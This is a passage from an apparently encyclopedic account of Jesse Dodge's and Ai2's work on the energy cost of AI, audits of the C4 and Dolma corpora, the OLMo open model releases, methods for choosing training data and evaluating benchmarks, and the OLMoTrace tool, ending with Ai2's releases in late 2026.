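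*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) says a direct rebound occurs when computation becomes more efficient and demand for it responds to the lower cost. The second condition seems likely to hold for AI services. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes Google's figure that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in one year. Total energy for such prompts would fall only if their number grew less than 33-fold. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) adds that even if companies train fewer large models, cheaper AI ends up in search engines, office software and phones, and each addition looks minor on its own.

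Morrison and colleagues raised the same concern about their own field, where companies put small models in more products because they are cheap to run. In their simulations, OLMo 2 7B would need to answer between about 1 billion and 21 billion requests before the emissions from using it matched those from training it. They noted that a popular service could reach a few billion requests in weeks or months.

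Some rebound is welcome under Dodge's argument about inequality, since he wanted more people to be able to run experiments, but it is a much bigger problem for Schwartz's argument about emissions. Methods that need less computing can widen access while total emissions grow, so the paper's two aims can conflict.

Patterson and colleagues noted that data centers' energy use rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while their computing capacity rose by 550%. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency put data centers' electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected about 945 by 2030, with AI as the main driver of the increase. These totals cover every use of data centers, so they do not show how much research or training contributes, but efficiency gains are no longer holding overall demand steady.

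### Conference tracks, policy and reporting

Dodge and Schwartz tried to get the NLP field to reward work on efficiency. They said on the Practical AI podcast that they had struggled to find a venue for work that made a model five times faster without making it more accurate. They helped set up the "green" and "efficient" NLP tracks at major conferences so that such papers would get suitable reviewers and an audience.

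The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the ACL conference, also appointed a 12-member working group on the cost of research that included Dodge, Schwartz, Smith and Strubell. Arase, Blunsom and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient NLP policy document*, asked the community for comments on the group's draft recommendations. The recommendations drew on the 2021 survey, in which 76% of respondents said they would benefit if developers released small versions of their models alongside large ones. ACL (2022) posted the policy document in April 2022. That June, Dodge, Strubell, Schwartz and Iryna Gurevych followed up with a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany, where they planned work on an efficiency benchmark and further policies.

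*Efficient Methods for Natural Language Processing* (Treviso, Lee et al., 2022), a survey that Dodge co-wrote, adopted the cost relation from *Green AI* to define efficiency. A 2025 systematic review of Green AI found that researchers widely cite the definition of the term in *Green AI*.

Reporting has improved less clearly. In 2022 Dodge and colleagues wrote that carbon reporting was becoming more common, with NeurIPS asking authors for it, but was not yet the norm. Some large developers have since published figures. Meta gave electricity and emissions for training its final Llama models, and Google gave a single emissions total for pretraining its Gemma models. Neither company gave figures for development. Morrison and colleagues found that, as of 2025, most publicly available models came with no environmental figures, and that companies rarely gave any for models they kept private. Of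 the 897 notable models in the database that Morand and colleagues used, only 131 (15%) had both a training time and a number of chips on record, the basic information for estimating energy use. Because the database spans many years, this overall figure could hide a recent improvement.

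## Training data, evaluation and tracing for OLMo

Many developers keep their training data secret, and public web corpora are too large for anyone to read. Dodge's first large study of this problem examined C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers had built to train the language model T5.

### The C4 audit

C4 contains 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 365 million web pages. Its makers took the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and applied filters meant to leave only natural English. They published the filtering scripts but not the text, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put a searchable copy online and reported where the text came from, what it contained and what the filters had removed.

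Google's patent site was the largest source in the corpus. US military sites supplied 33.9 million tokens, which surprised the team but was only about 0.02% of the total. Of 175,000 sampled pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the US. Server location only roughly indicates who wrote a page, because many sites use data centers abroad.

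Software produced some of the text in C4. Google's patent site automatically translates foreign patents into English, and more than 10% of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require filings in another language. The share translated by machine may be lower, since some applicants supply their own English version. Other patents were scanned, and the software that converted them to text introduced spelling errors and left out words.

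The team also searched C4 for test examples from common benchmarks, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. For tasks such as summarization, C4 contained between 1.9% and 24.9% of the reference answers, so a model trained on it could score well by recalling them. The highest figure was 53.6%, for the sentences in QNLI, a question-answering test. This overlap is less worrying because the sentences come from Wikipedia and appeared in C4 without the test's answers.

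One of C4's filters deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to clean up a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Using a program that estimates dialect, they found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be deleted. In a sample of these deleted pages that the team read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

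The dialect figures are the least certain, because the program was trained on tweets and may have treated swearing as a sign of dialect, which would exaggerate the gap. But the hand-checked pages show that the filter deleted ordinary writing about gay people, including discussions of same-sex marriage. The team recommended against using blocklists to build web corpora.

They also tried to connect a model's behavior to its data. A question-answering model derived from T5 favored Jewish people over Arab people when it had to choose between them. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The two patterns match, but the team acknowledged that they had not shown one caused the other.

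### Tools for inspecting any corpus

The C4 audit covered one corpus, but *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), with Dodge as last author, introduced general tools for auditing corpora. One tool searches a corpus for documents that contain a given phrase. The other counts things across the whole corpus, such as document lengths, source websites or phone numbers.

Some counts would need too much memory if the counting tool compared full texts. Finding duplicates in C4 this way would take more than 800 gigabytes, so the tool converts each document into a short code, or hash. Identical documents always get the same hash, but different ones occasionally do too, which slightly reduces accuracy.

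The team ran 16 analyses on ten corpora. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile, another popular corpus, were also duplicates, though its makers had repeated some sources on purpose. Duplicates can waste training time and make a model more likely to memorize text. The Pile also had 7,533 empty documents, and a string of ten question marks appeared 9 million times in C4.

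### How Ai2 built Dolma

Ai2 then built its own corpus, *Dolma*, by reducing about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11 terabytes of English, or three trillion tokens (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024).

| Source | Type of text | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 2,479 |
| GitHub | Code | 411 |
| Reddit | Social media | 89 |
| Semantic Scholar | Scientific papers | 70 |
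| Project Gutenberg | Public-domain books | 6 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Reference works | 4 |

Web pages make up 81% of the total and needed the most cleaning, which went as follows:

1. The team collected 25 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. Existing software kept the pages it judged to be English and removed very common paragraphs, mostly headers and menus. This cut the text from 175 terabytes to 28.
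2. They removed repeated copies of the same web address, which eliminated 53.2% of the remaining documents, and then documents with identical text, which eliminated another 14.9% of what was left.
3. They filtered for quality with simple rules. One rule, borrowed from C4, deletes paragraphs that do not end in punctuation.
4. They removed sentences that a classifier scored as hateful or sexual, and masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If a page had more than five of these, they deleted the page.
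5. They removed repeated paragraphs, such as the same author's biography under every article.

To choose between filters, the team trained a model with about 1.2 billion parameters on each version of the data and compared the results on eight benchmarks. A strict setting of the toxicity filter generally produced better models, but the team chose a lenient one because they needed enough text to reach their target size. The strict setting removed 29% to 35% of the text, and the lenient one removed 5.5% to 7.3%. They filtered web pages with classifiers instead of a blocklist like C4's, but noted that classifiers can discriminate against minorities too.

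Ai2 released the corpus under a license that allows reuse with attribution, along with the software that made it.

### What OLMo published, and who did what

A record of training over time matters as much to researchers as the finished model, because it lets them see when a model learned something and from which text. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, along with the Dolma dataset, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and more than 500 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Anyone can use these to reconstruct which text the model saw at each step.

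Other developers had held back some or all of this. Mistral published the weights of its Mixtral model with a brief report. MosaicML described the mixture of data used to train its MPT models but did not release the data, and Falcon's developers released part of theirs. Earlier projects such as Pythia and BLOOM had been much more open, and LLM360 had similar aims to OLMo. Ai2 combined this openness with better performance. OLMo 7B averaged 69.3 on eight standard tests, compared with 70.5 for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 63.0 for the similarly sized Pythia model.

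According to the Dolma paper, Soldaini and Kyle Lo led the project, and Soldaini also worked on data collection, the software and most of the filters. Groeneveld wrote the program that detects duplicates. Beltagy, Dodge and Groeneveld led the OLMo project and coordinated Dolma with the rest of its work. All three were among the 14 people who worked on the experiments that compared filters.

Dodge and Ian Magnusson developed the method for removing benchmark examples from the training data. Dodge had previously measured this kind of contamination in C4. He, David Atkinson, Jennifer Dumas and Crystal Nam also led most of the work on licensing and release policy, including the assessment of legal risk. His role in OLMo itself is harder to infer from the author order, where he is fifth from last.

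### Choosing data from small experiments

The Dolma team acknowledged filters that helped a small model might not help a larger one. Nearly all developers take this risk because training a full-size model on every candidate corpus would cost too much, so they rarely find out whether the data they chose through small experiments was the best.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *DataDecide*, with Dodge as last author. They trained 1,050 models, one for every combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 3 random seeds. The corpora included Dolma, C4 and variants with different filters. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, a prediction that guessing would get right half the time.

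Comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs. Training each one took about 2% of the computation used for the largest model, because the team increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size. The team also tried eight versions of a more elaborate method, which trains models of several sizes, fits a curve to their scores and extends it to the target size. None gave better decisions for the same computation.

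The choice of benchmark made a large difference. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave useful rankings with about 100,000 times less computation than the final models needed. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hardly better than guessing until the models were at full size. The scoring method also mattered, because a small model may get most hard questions wrong whichever corpus it was trained on, but the probability it assigns to the correct answer can still reveal a difference. Using these probabilities as scores, five benchmarks, including two coding tests, predicted over 80% of decisions from 0.01% of the computation.

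Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for the reason some benchmarks work better than others, again with Dodge as last author. They defined two quantities:

Signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across a set of similar-sized models

Noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

Suppose a group of models scores between 40 and 50 on a benchmark, with an average of 45. The signal is 10/45, or 0.22. If a typical model's score varies by 0.5 points from one checkpoint to the next, the noise is 0.5/45, or 0.011, and the signal is 20 times the noise. If it varies by 2.5 points, the signal is only 4 times the noise, and the order of the models is much more likely to be due to chance.

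The ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models predicted the right choice of data. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well, since scores must be both spread out across models and steady to be of much help. Noise alone did help predict how far off the extended curves would be, with a correlation of 0.65.

Measuring noise this way takes little compute. In 2020, Dodge had needed 2,100 training runs to show how much BERT's scores depended on random seeds. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with different seeds and data orders. The benchmarks on which those models' scores varied most were also the ones on which scores varied most across a single model's last checkpoints, so a developer can estimate the effect of seeds and data order from one run.

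They suggested improving evaluation by averaging the scores of several checkpoints, using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scoring, and dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Some benchmarks became more reliable with fewer than half their questions.

The largest models in DataDecide had 1 billion parameters, so its 80% figure may not hold for much larger ones. A high signal-to-noise ratio shows only that a benchmark ranks models consistently, and the benchmark may still test something nobody needs. Groeneveld and colleagues had cautioned that many of OLMo's own tests are little like the ways people use chatbots.

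### Tracing outputs to training text

In the C4 audit, Dodge could compare a model's bias only with word counts for the whole corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that searches a model's training data for the exact words of its answer and shows the matching documents within seconds.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text. It then retrieves documents containing them and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the answer, giving rare words more weight. It can search trillions of tokens quickly because Ai2 has sorted every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find a phrase, a computer repeatedly halves the part of the sorted list where it could be, which takes about 42 steps for 4 trillion tokens.

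If a model writes that the Space Needle "opened for the 1962 World's Fair" in Seattle, OLMoTrace might highlight those words and show a web page that contains them. The user can then read the page to check the claim. But the words on the page might describe the Seattle monorail, which opened for the same fair, instead of the Space Needle.

Even a matching page about the Space Needle would not show where the model got the fact. Hundreds of other pages may state it in different words, and the model might have written the same sentence without being trained on the matching page. To show that a passage caused an output, researchers would have to retrain the model without it or estimate the effect of doing so.

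Other researchers have found limits to exact matching. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on answers to moral questions by OLMo 2 32B and found little overlap with the training text in any language. Of the matching words, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions, though a decision is presumably too short to contain many. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well at finding the source of code fragments seven tokens long. It did much worse than a rival method on fragments of more than 15 tokens, because renamed variables broke up the matches.

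### Objections to open corpora

Publishing a corpus exposes its makers to complaints, most obviously about copyright, that companies can avoid by keeping theirs secret. Soldaini and colleagues left out Books3, a collection of pirated books already the subject of lawsuits, and used public-domain books and permissively licensed code. They admitted that the web pages in their corpus probably include copyrighted text and said that no tool could reliably find it at that scale. They defended the release by arguing that all their sources were publicly available and that other developers were already training on them.

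That answer is only partly convincing. An author who objects to companies using her work has no reason to accept another organization copying and distributing it. But she can search Dolma for her work, which she cannot do with a secret corpus.

The team masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, following a 2023 analysis by Nishant Subramani, Sasha Luccioni, Dodge and Margaret Mitchell. Simple pattern matching can find these kinds of personal data accurately, but would miss a person's medical history or home address. Ai2 also provides a form for requesting removal, but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

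The third objection is that people may misuse an open model. Groeneveld and colleagues accepted this risk, arguing that openness also speeds up research on preventing harm, and that a stricter license would achieve little because similar models were already freely available. The second argument is reasonable for a model slightly weaker than Llama 2, but it would not justify releasing one more capable than anything else the public could download. Safety training cut OLMo's rate of toxic answers from 81.4% to 1.7% on prompts designed to provoke hateful text, but Ai2 also published the version without that training, so the risk remains.

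### OLMo in late 2026

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* introduced the second generation of OLMo in January 2025, and the largest model in that generation eventually had 32 billion parameters. Ai2's *Olmo 3* followed on November 20, 2025, with a new spelling of the name, and Ai2 updated it to version 3.1 three weeks later. Ai2 presented two more models, Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, at a conference in October 2026.

On November 30, 2026, Ai2 announced its newest models, which are much smaller, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presented the five models as a successor to Pythia, which researchers have used since 2023 to study how models memorize text and gain abilities. The release includes the training data, the code and 1,707 checkpoints (oaoage, *Ai2 の Olmicro*, 2026). The largest model needs about a fifth of the memory of a conventional design to process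 long texts. Further training raised its score on a set of math problems from 37.4% to 77.3%, but newer models such as Qwen3.5 do better on long texts.

Few other developers release as much. In the October 2026 lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who co-wrote the OLMo paper, listed OLMo with Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM and a newer project called Marin as models that come with their data and code. He contrasted them with the better-known open models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which come with weights alone. He put Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data.

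Ai2 has continued its open releases since the departures of 2026, but its plans now extend well beyond general-purpose language models. Olmicro was the first of four releases in a series that, according to Ai2, also covers research agents and models that handle images. The next day, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches for information and writes reports. Smith's project on open models for science gives the institute money for larger work. However, the Olmicro models are less than a tenth the size of the largest OLMo 2 model, and most of the people who led the earlier versions now work elsewhere.
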